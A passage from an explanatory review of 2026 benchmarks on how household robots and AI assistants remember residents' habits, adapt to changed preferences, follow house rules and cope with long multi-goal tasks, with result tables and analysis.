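| Last-seen | 95.0% | 82.1% |
| Claim store | 86.9% | 77.0% |
| ACE-style playbook | 85.3% | 76.0% |

These figures cover ten households over 31 days, with eight questions a day. The differences between the top three methods are too small to be reliable, but last-seen beats both methods that rely on notes.

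The notes do contain useful information. When Wang and Srivastava hid them from the claim store's model, the share of correct first rooms fell by 23.5 points. But because the notes are written at night, they are always a little out of date. A version of last-seen that updated its list only at night did no better than the claim store. In a rerun, the claim store got the first room right 75.8 percent of the time. Showing the model that day's sightings raised this to 79.9 percent, and adding the older ones raised it to 84.1 percent. So about half of the gain came from fresh information and half from old information that the notes had lost.

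### Before, during and after

Every method does badly on the day of a change, which can't be seen in the overall figures. The next table covers only the objects whose usual daytime spot changes during the illness.

| First room right | Days 10–13 (normal) | Day 14 (illness begins) | Day 24 (normal routine returns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-seen | 81.6% | 33.5% | 42.2% |
| History only | 81.0% | 35.2% | 49.6% |
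| History and notes | 85.3% | 34.0% | 63.5% |

All the methods recover during the illness, and the two with both a language model and sightings recover faster than last-seen. The language model helps most when the first room searched is wrong. On the first day of the illness, history and notes found the moved objects within three rooms 57 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for last-seen, which cannot suggest a room where it has never seen the object. Their advantage over last-seen is largest when the robot sees little of the home. In five other households, history and notes got the first room right 4.4 points more often than last-seen with four questions a day, and 1.2 points more often with 24 questions.

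Wang and Srivastava conclude that notes add nothing measurable once the model can read the sightings, and the averages support this. On day 24, though, the model scored 14 points higher with history and notes than with history only, so notes about the old routine may help a robot return to it. The evidence is weak because it comes from one day and at most 80 questions.

### When the illness returns

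In a separate run of 50 days, the same resident falls ill again on days 32 to 41. A robot that kept what it learned during the first illness should do better on day 32 than it did on day 14. The next table shows how many percentage points each method lost on the first day of each illness, compared with its average over the previous four days. It covers only objects that move to a different room. For three methods, Wang and Srivastava also repeated the run with every sighting from the first illness deleted.

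| Method | Drop on day 14 | Drop on day 32 | Drop on day 32, first illness deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-seen | 59 | 31 | 61 |
| History only | 47 | 25 | 33 |
| History and notes | 57 | 29 | 45 |
| Claim store | 51 | 48 | Not tested |
| ACE-style playbook | 66 | 63 | Not tested |

The methods that kept sightings lost about half as much in the second illness as in the first, while those that relied on notes lost nearly as much as before. Deleting the sightings from the first illness removed all of last-seen's improvement, so the improvement must have come from them.

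Last-seen does better on day 32 than on day 14, but not because it recognizes the illness. By day 32 the glass has been back in the kitchen for over a week, so the kitchen is at the top of last-seen's list and the robot looks there first. The bedroom is still on the list, so the robot soon finds the glass there, moves the bedroom to the top and gets later questions right. The version that updates its list only at night keeps the same rooms but does no better on day 32 than on day 14, so keeping old information helps last-seen only because it can also update during the day.

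The recurrence result comes from three households and 24 questions on day 32, so the sizes of the drops are uncertain. Search mistakes are also easy to correct. A robot that wrongly looks in the kitchen first loses a minute and then tries the next place on its list. It can't recover that way after making an ill resident their usual breakfast.

### How the notes lost the illness

A week after the resident recovered in the 31-day run, the three methods that write notes still had a total of 426 notes that placed an object where it had gone during the illness. None of these notes mentioned that anyone had been ill. Instead, 238 applied at a time of day and 133 applied "always". A note that the glass is on the nightstand in the afternoon is accurate during the illness but misleading afterward. The next update may correct the note by removing the nightstand from it, but the robot will need that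 location again if the illness returns.

Wang and Srivastava also tried telling the model the cause of the change. In eight runs with history and notes, they told it in one sentence on night 13 that a resident was ill and staying home, and asked what would change. The model predicted this well. On day 14, for 47 of 59 questions about the resident's moved objects, the answer was in one of the rooms it had predicted.

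The model then dropped the explanation in seven of the eight runs, and in three of those it did so within three nights. In one household it had correctly predicted that Tomas's belongings would be in the bedroom or living room. The next night it read that the robot had seen Tomas in the office once, and it withdrew the note about his illness. In the same update it recorded that his glass had been on the nightstand from morning until mid-afternoon, which supported the note.

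This suggests that the model can work out how an illness changes a routine but doesn't reliably record it for later. The experiment used one model with its reasoning mode turned off, and a model that reasoned before revising its notes might do better. Wang and Srivastava also haven't shown that the notes failed on day 32 because the cause was lost.

### Knowing when a habit applies

The notes went wrong because they recorded a pattern without the circumstances in which it held. *HABIT-Bench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can work out those circumstances from a long history. The test uses only text and involves no robot. It has 3,328 multiple-choice questions about food, finance, software and travel, and 114 invented users, each with a history of 124 to 540 conversations.

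Each question describes a new request and offers four actions, all of them designed to be reasonable for someone. The wrong ones are often based on a real part of the user's history, used in one of three wrong ways:

- **Applying an outdated choice.** A user used to freeze a missing bank card and review the account before deciding on a replacement, but later switched to locking the card at once. An assistant that still freezes the card first is following the old routine.
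- **Stretching a habit too far.** A user likes raw vegetables cut into diagonal slivers, but accepted small cubes for a platter that guests shared. When the user makes another shared platter, slivers are the wrong choice.
- **Treating a suggestion as settled.** The assistant once proposed a procedure and the user never agreed to it. Its presence in the history doesn't make it the user's preference.

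The vegetable question also includes an option based on an exception, when the user accepted half-moons for a salad packed in advance but said this didn't apply to future salads. Always following the newest choice doesn't work either, because some questions are about which arrangement applied on an earlier date.

Zhang and colleagues compared eight memory systems, which extract and organize information from the conversations, with simpler methods that search for relevant conversations. Random guessing would score 25 percent. The figures are averages over the four subjects.

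| What the model receives | Qwen3-235B-A22B | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| Conversations found by keyword | 32.5% | 33.0% |
| Conversations found by meaning | 31.3% | 33.2% |
| Output of the best memory system, A-MEM | 33.1% | 33.6% |
| A compressed version of the history | 31.0% | 42.0% |

The best memory system scores within a point of the best simple search for both models. With GLM, a compressed history beats all eight memory systems by at least eight points. The memory systems also require a lot of computation. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-8B, A-MEM took about 55 hours of processing time to build memories for 32 users.

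With Qwen3-235B-A22B, almost all the benefit of having a history came from food and travel questions. On finance questions, it did worse with every memory system than with no history, although the differences were small and all the scores were close to chance. The compressed history raised GLM's score from 23 to 34 percent on finance and from 23 to 38 percent on software. Questions on these two subjects combine two or three habits, and the model has to find both the conversation that listed the options and the later one in which the user chose "the second".

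Poor search explains only part of this. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B-A22B the relevant conversations directly, it answered only 58 percent of food questions and 43 percent of finance questions correctly. Ambiguous questions probably don't explain these errors, at least for food, because two human reviewers given the relevant evidence matched the intended answer on 200 and 199 of 200 food questions. The model scored over 98 percent in every subject when it was given the habit itself, but that input also included the required action, which left the model little to work out.

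Neither model is among the strongest of late 2026, and the overall scores don't show which of the three errors was most common. They do show that a model can have a resident's history in memory and still often fail to identify which part of it currently applies.

### Adapting quickly and adapting reliably

An assistant also has to decide how much evidence it needs before accepting that a habit has changed. *AdaHome* (Lim, Li and Stein, 2026) measures this with a smart-home assistant that controls lights, heaters and other devices. The assistant runs on Llama 3.2-3B, a model small enough for a cheap home computer. The resident makes a vague request, such as "movie night", and confirms or corrects the settings the assistant proposes.

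The test has 30 sequences of eight requests. In some, the resident wants the same settings every time. In others, they want something different for a short while and then return to their usual settings, or they change their preference for good. Lim and colleagues report four measures:

- **Consistency** is how often the assistant reproduces the right settings when the preference never changes.
- **Recovery rate** is how often it returns to the usual settings after a temporary exception.
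- **Adaptation success** is how often it ends up following a preference that has changed for good.
- **Adaptation delay** is how many requests it takes to do so.

They compare AdaHome with a retrieval baseline, which searches for similar past requests and adds them to the prompt of the same small model.

| Measure | Retrieval baseline | AdaHome |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52.5% | 87.5% |
| Recovery rate | 10% | 80% |
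| Adaptation success | 30% | 100% |
| Adaptation delay | 2.0 requests | 2.6 requests |

The baseline adapts in only 30 percent of the sequences with a lasting change. Its average delay of 2.0 requests presumably covers only those successes, because a sequence in which it never adapts has no delay to measure. AdaHome's average is higher, but it covers every sequence, including the hard ones. In the published example of a lasting change, four requests follow the old preference and four follow the new one. If each of the baseline's failures counted as a delay of five requests, one more than the example allows, its average would be 4.1.

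Besides updating slowly, the baseline gets the settings right only about half the time even when nothing changes, so the small model must often ignore or misread the past requests in its prompt. AdaHome avoids this by using a formula to choose the settings. Repeating the last confirmed settings would probably have been a stronger baseline. In a stable sequence of eight requests, it would be right every time after the first, which is 87.5 percent accuracy.

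### One movie night with the light off

AdaHome's formula is a weighted vote among up to ten similar past requests. For each one, *S* is how similar its meaning is to the new request, from 0 to 1, and *d* is how many days ago it happened. Its weight is

w = S³ × e^(−0.1d)

so a request loses half its influence in about a week. The probability that a device should be on is the total weight of the past requests for which it was on, divided by the total weight of them all.

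Suppose a resident has had four movie nights with the light on, and on the fifth asks for it off. If this is an exception, perhaps because of a headache, the light should be on again for the next three movie nights. If it is a lasting change, the light should stay off. The table counts the evenings on which an assistant would propose the wrong setting, excluding the first evening. These counts hold if the resident corrects every mistake, the requests are equally similar, and the assistant turns the light on when the probability that the resident wants it on is above one half.

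| How the assistant decides | Wrong evenings if it was an exception | Wrong evenings if it was a lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the previous evening | 2 | 1 |
| Follows the majority of past evenings | 1 | 4 |
| AdaHome's formula, movies every day | 1 | 3 |
| AdaHome's formula, movies once a week | 2 | 1 |

An assistant that copies the previous evening mistakes the exception for a new habit. One that follows the majority keeps the light on for the rest of the sequence, even though the resident now wants it off. AdaHome's formula can make either mistake, depending on how often the resident watches movies. With daily movies, the probability of turning the light on falls to 0.76, then 0.60, then 0.49, so the resident has to correct the assistant three times. With weekly movies, last week's request has a weight of 0.50 and the four earlier ones total 0.46, so a single request made during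 a headache outweighs the four before it.

Changing the half-life only exchanges one mistake for the other. On the sixth evening, the assistant has the same record in both cases, so any rule that uses only this record will make the same choice for both residents, and it will be wrong for one of them. The assistant also needs a record of why the light was off. In one of AdaHome's test sequences, the resident mentions a headache when asking for the unusual setting, but the formula has no way to store that as the reason for an exception.

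### Learning from corrections

A correction can supply the reason as well as the right answer. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Kate, who tells a robot that her favorite drink is Coke. The next day she is sleepy, and the robot brings her Coke again because it treated her answer as a rule for every occasion. She replies that she prefers tea when she is sleepy, and the robot can store both the drink and the condition. Later her taste changes to coffee, and she has to correct the robot again.

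PAHF (Personalized Agents from Human Feedback) lets an agent ask one question before it acts and learn from a correction afterward. In the experiment, an agent using GPT-4o chose and placed objects for 40 simulated users. It first learned each user's preferences and took a test without any help. The users' preferences then changed, often to the opposite, and the agent had another chance to learn before a second test.

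| Agent | Tasks correct, original preferences | Tasks correct, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Asks before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Learns from corrections | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Does both | 70.5% | 68.8% |

After the change, the agent that can only ask does worse than an agent with no memory. By then it rarely asks, because its memory already contains an answer and nothing in the request suggests that the answer is wrong. This is a serious problem for any method that asks only when uncertain. But an outdated memory isn't always worse than none. In a similar test with online shopping, the agent that could only ask scored 56.0 percent after the change, compared with 27.0 percent for the agent without memory.

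Liang and colleagues also prove that, without corrections, even a single change can make the number of mistakes grow in proportion to the number of tasks. If each correction fully reveals what the user now wants, an agent need make only one mistake per change. In this proof, a one-off exception counts as two changes, one away from the usual preference and one back. An agent that updates immediately therefore makes two mistakes, like the assistant that copies the previous movie night. The experiment doesn't include a return to the original preferences, so agents score better by replacing old information that the robot in the illness study would have needed again.

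An agent can also avoid relying on outdated information by checking with the resident more often. *DomusMind* (Xu, Wan and Xue, 2026) simulates a home in which software suggests actions such as turning on a light or unlocking a door. The agent can carry out the suggestion, ask the resident to confirm it, or take no action. Partway through, the resident becomes much less tolerant of automation and more protective of privacy. An agent with a fixed profile of the resident handled 69 percent of suggestions correctly just before the change and 26 percent afterward. An agent that kept updating its profile handled 80 percent correctly both times.

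The updating agent also asked for confirmation on 76 percent of suggestions over the whole run, compared with 19 percent for the fixed-profile agent. The scoring strongly favors asking, because an agent that always asked would fail only when a device malfunctioned. An agent with direct access to the resident's true profile asked on 44 percent of suggestions and handled 53 percent correctly overall, compared with 64 percent for the updating agent. Much of the updating agent's advantage may therefore come from asking often rather than from tracking the change well.

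## LUDIUS: stated house rules and remembered preferences over one week

Few of the experiments so far test house rules, and none compares them with personal preferences in the same home. LUDIUS, which Kim and colleagues released in November 2026, tests both with the same models and harness. It is the most direct test yet of the claim that agents follow stated rules but miss habits, and its results don't fit that claim.

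The team works at LUDO Robotics, a subsidiary of the South Korean game publisher KRAFTON. According to The Korea Times' *Krafton unveils Ludi 0.2, AI designed to help robots work with humans* (2026), the company is also building its own robot AI and promotes its ability to understand people, so it has a commercial interest in which skills a benchmark emphasizes. This matters little for comparing rules with preferences, though, and other companies' models scored highest in LUDIUS.

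### Six simulated weeks

LUDIUS has six editions, each covering one simulated week. Three follow ordinary households. Margaret and Arthur are married and older, Theo and Aria are engaged, and Emily and Mina are roommates. Each of these editions has 150 scored episodes spread over 15 social skills, including following house rules ("norm compliance") and using what the robot has learned about a person ("memory and personalization"). The other three have 100 scored episodes each. One covers requests that affect several people, one covers safety, and one covers a family celebration of the Korean New Year.

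Another 210 episodes are unscored and supply background. On Tuesday, for example, Margaret mentions a drink she likes, and on Thursday the robot has to remember it.

Most episodes last two to four simulated minutes and allow 30 to 90 commands, such as searching a room, picking something up, handing it over or speaking. The robot gets a panoramic picture of the room and the residents' speech as text with the speaker's name. A language model plays the residents, mostly by choosing from reactions that Kim and colleagues prepared for each episode.

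### Scoring actions and words

A program scores the robot's actions wherever it can. In one episode, Margaret asks for "my usual bowl". Earlier in the week she called the blue bowl her usual one, and Arthur called the green one his. The robot passes if Margaret is holding the blue bowl at the end.

Other checks cover the whole episode. If an object must stay in place, the robot fails as soon as it moves the object, even if it later puts it back.

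A judge model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reads the conversation to score behavior that depends on what the robot says. For example, Theo asks the robot to keep a wedding slideshow secret from Aria. When she asks about it, the robot fails if it reveals the slideshow, hints at it or lies. Three people independently scored 50 of the judge's items, and the judge agreed with the majority on 46.

Of the 450 household episodes, 272 use only action and state checks. These include most of the episodes on house rules and on memory, so errors by the judge should have little effect on the comparison between the two groups. An episode passes only if the robot meets every requirement, with no partial credit.

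### What the robot has in front of it

The robot always has the house rules in its prompt, but it has to search a memory for personal preferences. GPT-5.6 Sol writes this memory before each episode, and Mem0, one of the memory systems in WorldLines, stores it.

Each search returns ten facts. Five are those closest in meaning to the search terms. The other five also get a bonus for being recent:

bonus = 0.2 × e^(−d/0.5)

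*d* is how many days older the fact is than the newest one in memory. Suppose it is Thursday morning and the newest facts are from Wednesday. Those facts get the full 0.2, while Margaret's remark from Tuesday gets only 0.03, so the robot will find her remark only if its wording is close enough to the search.

The robot's mistakes don't carry over from one episode to the next, because its memory of earlier days comes from a script in which it always behaved correctly.

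### Reversing the rules

A robot that serves Grandpa before the children may be following the rule in its prompt or a custom it learned in training. To separate the two, Kim and colleagues reversed the rules and the scoring in 11 episodes from the New Year edition. The children now eat first, so a robot that relies on custom passes the original episode and fails the reversed one.

Of the 77 pairs of model and episode (seven models, 11 episodes), the analysis includes the 57 in which the model passed under the original rules. In 56 of those, the model also passed under the reversed rules. For example, one original rule requires the robot to use both hands when it gives something to an elder. GPT-5.6 Sol used both hands under that rule and one hand under the reversed rule. In the only failure, Gemini 4 Argon searched its memory so many times that it ran out of calls, which doesn't suggest that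 it preferred the old custom.

This is good evidence that the models use the rule they are given. Wu and colleagues used similar reasoning in choosing only standing rules that contradict an assistant's default behavior.

The count of 56 out of 57 leaves out every pair in which the model failed the original episode, so it doesn't mean that models follow house rules 98 percent of the time. It includes only one of GPT-4o's 11 possible pairs, but 85 percent of the other six models' pairs. That 85 percent is close to how those six do on the full New Year edition, where each passes between 77 and 87 percent of the 100 episodes and GPT-4o passes 37 percent.

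Those scores don't measure rule-following alone either, because they also depend on whether the robot completes the task. In one episode, Emma has an exam that afternoon and wants something filling. A house rule forbids seaweed soup before an exam, and Grandma has said that everyone may now share the food from the family ceremony, including the rice cakes. The robot has to give Emma the rice cakes and keep her away from the soup.

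In the four published runs that failed, every robot followed the rule and said to skip the soup, but Emma never got the rice cakes. GPT-6 Astra wished her good luck but didn't fetch them. Kimi K3 held them back for the ceremony, although Grandma had already given permission. Calculating a compliance rate would require counting the episodes in which a robot broke a rule.

### Rules and preferences compared

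Six models, the best from each company, average 87.4 percent on memory and personalization across the three ordinary households, which ranks the skill fourth of 15. The table shows how the same models did in the New Year edition and in the edition about several people.

| Model | New Year rules | Several people | All six editions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85% | 77% | 83.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 87% | 71% | 82.0% |
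| Grok 4.7 | 87% | 63% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 78% | 62% | 75.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 72% | 56% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 62% | 42% | 60.5% |
| Average | 78.5% | 61.8% | 74.7% |

The models average 78.5 percent on the New Year rules, about nine points lower than on memory. The New Year family is a different household, but norm compliance also ranks below memory in the ordinary households. Norm compliance and five other skills together average about 77 percent, calculated from the averages that Kim and colleagues report. Norm compliance is also one of the four skills in which the leading models most often attempt the wrong thing rather than fail to carry out the right one.

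The models do somewhat better with remembered preferences than with stated rules, even though the rules are always in the prompt and the robot has to search for the preferences. This contradicts the simple form of the claim, at least for these models and this harness. The result doesn't show that models are better at learning habits than at following rules, because the memory episodes mostly don't test that.

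### Why the memory score is so high

The memory category covers routines and personal events, preferences, constraints such as allergies, and who owns which of several similar objects. In a typical example of a routine, a resident has had a glass of wine after 10 p.m. on several days. When they say late one evening that it's too early to sleep and ask for something to drink, the robot should bring wine.

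Neither the main results nor the supplement reports a separate score for routines, so a serious weakness there might not show in the overall score. If a quarter of the memory episodes tested routines, a model could fail half of those, pass everything else and still score 87.5 percent. This is a real possibility, given the weaker results on routines in *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization*. Separate scores would be feasible, since Zhang and colleagues already label preferences and routines as different kinds of memory in WorldLines.

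The robot may also not have to notice routines, because GPT-5.6 Sol reads the earlier scenes and writes down lasting facts, including people's schedules. If it writes that a resident usually has wine late in the evening, the model being tested only has to find that sentence. The robot is then given the habit in words, much as it is given a house rule.

The prompt also includes an instruction to check the robot's memory first when a request involves someone's belongings, plans or an earlier event. MEMENTO's acting prompt had no such instruction. The memory comes from a scripted week, so it contains none of the failed runs that greatly reduced Llama 3.1 8B's performance in MEMENTO.

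The tasks are also short. A preference usually needs to affect only one decision, such as which bowl to fetch, and the robot acts on it within a few minutes. Respecting five preferences throughout a breakfast task is much harder.

Guessing may raise the score further. If every memory episode offered two possible objects, a robot that knew the right one three quarters of the time and guessed the rest of the time would score about 87 percent. A run with no history would show how much guessing contributes, but Kim and colleagues report no such run.

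The rule episodes may simply be harder. Under the ban on speakers at night, for example, the robot has to work out how to provide the news silently, whereas in the bowl episode it only has to fetch the bowl once it knows which one is Margaret's. A fair test would use the same task for stated rules and remembered preferences. "Serve the soup in the blue bowl" could be a house rule in one version and something Margaret said on Tuesday in another.

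*Long-Horizon Embodied Decision-Making via Multimodal Memory Compression* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a matched comparison, though for a different kind of task. An agent explores 58 simulated homes and must choose the only one that meets all seven of a user's preferences. The user states these preferences directly in one set of tests, such as by asking for at least three bedrooms, and only implies them in the other, such as by saying that they cook large meals every day.

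GPT-5.4, the best model tested, chose the right home 67 percent of the time with stated preferences and 50 percent with implied ones. People scored 86 and 81 percent. This supports the idea that models lose more accuracy than people do when they have to work out what someone wants. However, the two sets use different homes and preferences, and the models' percentages all fit 18 tests per set, which would make the 17-point gap a difference of three tests. The implied preferences are also given as statements, so no agent had to learn that someone cooks a lot by watching them cook.

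### Facts the robot remembers but doesn't use

The same six models average only 66.1 percent on theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what each person knows, believes and wants. Individual scores range from 26.7 to 86.7 percent. In about half of the leading models' failures on this skill, a resident was about to act on an outdated belief about where something was, and the robot didn't correct them in time. Kim and colleagues conclude that a model can retrieve a memory without being able to reason about what it implies for someone else.

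Residents won't always ask for help when a preference becomes relevant. In one episode, Arthur is holding the blue towel when he announces that he has his towel and is going to wash up. Earlier he said that his towel was the gray one, and Margaret said that the blue one was for guests. The robot should tell him, without being asked, that he has the guest towel.

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3 did. GPT-5.6 Sol replied, "All right, Arthur." It might well have brought the gray towel if Arthur had asked for "my towel", because that request would have prompted it to search its memory. His actual remark contained no request, so the robot had to notice the color and see that it mattered.

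Kim and colleagues count this episode under proactive intervention, not memory, although it depends on one of Margaret's preferences. The 87.4 percent therefore mainly describes cases where a resident's request indicates which memory is relevant. A robot that waits for such requests could score well on memory and still leave a resident's preferences unmet for most of the day.

### When two residents want different things

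Every leading model scores lowest on the edition about several people. The average in the table is 61.8 percent, 16.7 points below the average for the New Year rules. The edition includes shared jobs and secrets as well as conflicts, so the low score doesn't measure conflict alone. Negotiation and persuasion, the skill that covers conflicting wishes, is also among the three weakest skills in the ordinary households.

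In one conflict, Margaret is still checking the couple's travel plans and asks the robot to leave her notebook open where it is. Arthur then asks the robot to pass him the notebook so he can check the departure time. The notebook has to stay in place throughout, and the robot has to explain the conflict and offer an alternative, such as Arthur reading it where it lies.

A preference score like the one in ADAPT can't handle this case without some way to combine two people's wishes. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, express the problem as choosing the action *a* that maximizes

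Σ wᵢ Uᵢ(a)

subject to any fixed rules. Uᵢ is how well the action suits person *i*, and wᵢ is how much priority that person has.

If Arthur reads the notebook on the table, he gets his departure time and Margaret keeps her page, so the robot should choose this option whatever the weights are. In another similar example from LUDIUS, one resident has a cold and has asked for no air conditioning in the living room, but another is hot, so the robot offers to cool that resident's own room.

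The weights matter when no such compromise exists, for example when both residents want to sit in the living room at different temperatures. Kim and colleagues designed each episode to have one appropriate outcome, so LUDIUS avoids most disputes of this kind. Real families would not always agree that only one outcome was appropriate, and some would think it reasonable to hand Arthur the notebook for ten seconds.

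Yang and colleagues settle conflicts by rank. In one of their scenarios, a chief executive tells an assistant to stop developing a model and an engineer tells it to continue, and the assistant should obey the chief executive. The 26 language models they tested followed instructions much less well when users disagreed. They also note that their test measures compliance with an explicit policy, and they leave weighing people's preferences to later work. Neither spouse in a married couple outranks the other, so a household robot would need either a rule from the residents or a good sense of when to ask them both.

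In this edition, a robot can work out the right compromise and still fail because it speaks from the wrong room or doesn't finish the job in time. Gemini 4 Argon aimed for an appropriate outcome in 82 percent of the episodes but passed only 62 percent.

### How much the harness adds

All of these scores come from the harness that Kim and colleagues built. To test its parts, they ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the three ordinary households, adding one part at a time.

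| Harness | Margaret and Arthur | Theo and Aria | Emily and Mina | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 41.6% | 46.3% | 50.7% | 46.2% |
| Adds better tools | 61.7% | 60.4% | 78.7% | 67.0% |
| Adds memory search | 83.9% | 73.0% | 75.3% | 77.4% |
| Adds prompt and context | 81.3% | 82.0% | 75.3% | 79.5% |

The largest gain, 20.8 points, comes from grouping and describing the robot's commands more clearly. Without this change, the model often wrote its reply as plain text instead of calling the speaking tool, a failure unrelated to knowing the residents.

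Memory search adds another 10.4 points. The two earlier versions already gave the model the full text of every earlier scene, so the gain comes from replacing a long transcript with a short list of relevant facts. This agrees with MEMENTO, where models had trouble finding the useful sentence among many old records.

Emily and Mina's scores fell by 3.4 points when the harness switched to memory search, even though Kim and colleagues had chosen the search settings on an earlier version of that household's week. The drop amounts to only about five episodes, so it may be chance. The last step, which added the system prompt and labels on people's faces, raised the average by 2.1 points, but the gain came entirely from Theo and Aria.

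A prompt that improves one model's score may not improve another's. Kim and colleagues had software rewrite the system prompt and tested the result on all six editions. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, rose from 26.8 to 39.6 percent, largely because the new prompt contained repeated reminders that residents hear only what the robot says through its speaking tool. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 74.3 to 71.9 percent, a drop that could be chance, and failed to speak in more episodes than before.

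Other robot experiments also show large effects. *HarnessVLN* (2026) added a memory of past events to a robot navigation system and raised its success rate by 7 points on each of two tasks. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) compared more than 4,000 configurations and used the results to build a harness that substantially improved robot performance without retraining any model.

The evidence from software agents is more divided. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9 percent in one harness and 55.4 percent in another. But when *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks, the choice of harness explained 0.3 percent of the variation in which tasks were solved, while the choice of model explained 2.7 percent.

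These results are compatible if harnesses mainly hurt performance when they lack something important. The three coding harnesses worked, while the minimal version of LUDIUS often left the robot mute. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which one harness scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to a benchmark and 73.4 percent with a full one. In the paper's own experiments, the best harness also changed with the model.

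A different harness could therefore change whether rules or preferences score higher in LUDIUS. Moving the rules into the searchable memory would probably lower the norm compliance score, and putting every resident's preferences in the opening prompt might raise the memory score. Kim and colleagues don't break their harness results down by skill, so it isn't clear how much of the 10.4-point gain from memory search came from remembering preferences rather than keeping track of other things.

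## LongAct: how much is lost because the task is long

LongAct, a benchmark that Zhu and colleagues released in May 2026, has much longer tasks than LUDIUS, averaging nine goals each. It shows how often a robot can meet every requirement on a long list, though it includes no personal preferences.

### Nine goals in one instruction

LongAct has 300 tasks in simulated homes with several rooms. In one task, the robot has to set up a bedroom desk for studying, with a laptop, a mug of pens, a cup of coffee and the lamp switched on.

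Zhu and colleagues remove most of the physical difficulty. The simulator gives the robot the distance to things around it and identifies which pixels belong to which object, and the robot can pick up or slice an object with a single command. It still has to find each object and stand where it can reach it.

Goal completion here is the share of objects on a task's checklist that end up in the right place and condition, and a task counts as fully completed only if all of them do.

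| System | Goals completed | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| Person with keyboard and mouse | 92.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 in HoloMind | 59.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B in HoloMind | 51.2% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5-mini in HoloMind | 38.4% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B alone | 6.1% | 0% |

The two scores can differ this much because a run that gets eight of nine objects right scores 89 percent on goals but zero on full completion. GPT-5 completes 16 runs in 100 perfectly. If every task counts equally, the other 84 average 51 percent on goals, or about half of the objects.

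Zhu and colleagues tested no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, so current models may do considerably better. All these scores come from detailed instructions. Performance dropped substantially with shorter instructions, which are closer to how people talk.

### What HoloMind adds

HoloMind is the harness that Zhu and colleagues built for these tasks. Its parts all use a vision-language model:

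- **The high-level planner** splits the instruction into goals and works out which depend on others. It puts goals in nearby places together to save walking.
- **The low-level planner** takes one goal, looks up where the objects are and writes the steps. An executor turns these into commands.
- **The spatial memory** is a map of the home with pictures and descriptions of every object the robot has seen.
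- **The episodic memory** records what the robot is holding, what it has finished and lessons such as that it can hold only one object at a time.
- **The critic** watches the other parts and can let them continue, ask for a small adjustment or send the task back for a new plan. In one run, the robot couldn't slice some bread, and the critic worked out that the bread had to be on a surface first.

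Zhu and colleagues removed three of these parts one at a time, using Qwen3-VL-32B throughout. They did not remove the spatial memory, so its contribution is unknown.

| Version | Goals completed | Tasks fully completed | Movement steps | Object actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full HoloMind | 51.2% | 15.0% | 1,692 | 29 |
| No high-level planner | 32.6% | 12.2% | 1,435 | 25 |
| No episodic memory | 51.3% | 17.7% | 2,221 | 36 |
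| No critic | 29.2% | 6.5% | 2,018 | 222 |

The planner and the critic each add about 20 percentage points of goal completion. The episodic memory adds none, but it saves the robot a lot of walking. The differences in full completion are less certain. The percentages are consistent with a set of about 107 tasks, and if that is the size, removing either the planner or the episodic memory changed the result of only three tasks.

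The low-level planner seems to need the strongest model. When Zhu and colleagues ran HoloMind on the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B and upgraded only that planner to the 32B model, goal completion rose from 24.5 to 42.8 percent. Upgrading any other single part added at most four points.

Zhu and colleagues examined 301 failed checklist items from runs in which the robot had perfect labels for every object. Execution errors, where the robot didn't reach the right position or used the wrong command, caused 46 percent of the failures. Planning errors caused 28 percent, and the rest came from objects that the robot failed to find, forgot or confused with others. Many of these mistakes could also happen in a short chore, and LongAct has no short versions of its tasks for comparison, so the 41 percent of goals that GPT-5 missed can't all be attributed to length.

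### Six requirements at once

Length matters more when a resident wants every requirement met. If a robot keeps each of *n* requirements with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, it keeps all of them with probability *pⁿ*. A robot that keeps each requirement 90 percent of the time would therefore keep all six requirements in a task only 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶). Six is realistic, since about 5.5 preferences apply to a typical ADAPT breakfast.

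| Chance of keeping each requirement | All of 3 | All of 6 | All of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 39% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 63% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 91% |

LongAct's results, though, suggest that goals don't succeed or fail independently. If GPT-5 completed each of nine goals independently 59 percent of the time, it would finish fewer than 1 percent of tasks, but it finished 16 percent. Successes must cluster in certain runs. Some tasks are easier or have fewer goals, and one mistake can ruin several goals at once. In one failed run, the robot put a book in the wrong place and didn't detect the error. This disrupted its work on the second book, and the task ended there.

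Perfect runs are more common when failures cluster in the same runs. If six requirements are each kept 90 percent of the time, the chance of keeping all six can be anywhere from 40 percent, if no run has more than one failure, to 90 percent, if all six always fail together. The 53 percent is one possibility within that range.

Mistakes can also cause further mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed for long but simple tasks. The models were more likely to go wrong once the context (the text a model processes when it answers) contained their own earlier errors. Larger models had the same problem, but letting models reason before answering reduced it.

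This effect lowers the average share of requirements the robot keeps but doesn't change the chance of a perfect run, because it begins only after the first mistake. Suppose the robot keeps each of six requirements 90 percent of the time until it makes a mistake and 70 percent of the time afterward. It still keeps all six in 53 percent of runs, but the average share it keeps falls from 90 to 86 percent. Raising that average to the sixth power would wrongly predict only 39 percent perfect runs. A benchmark should therefore report both the average preference score and how often a resident gets everything they wanted, because the first can't show the second.

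### More chances to fail, or a fading preference

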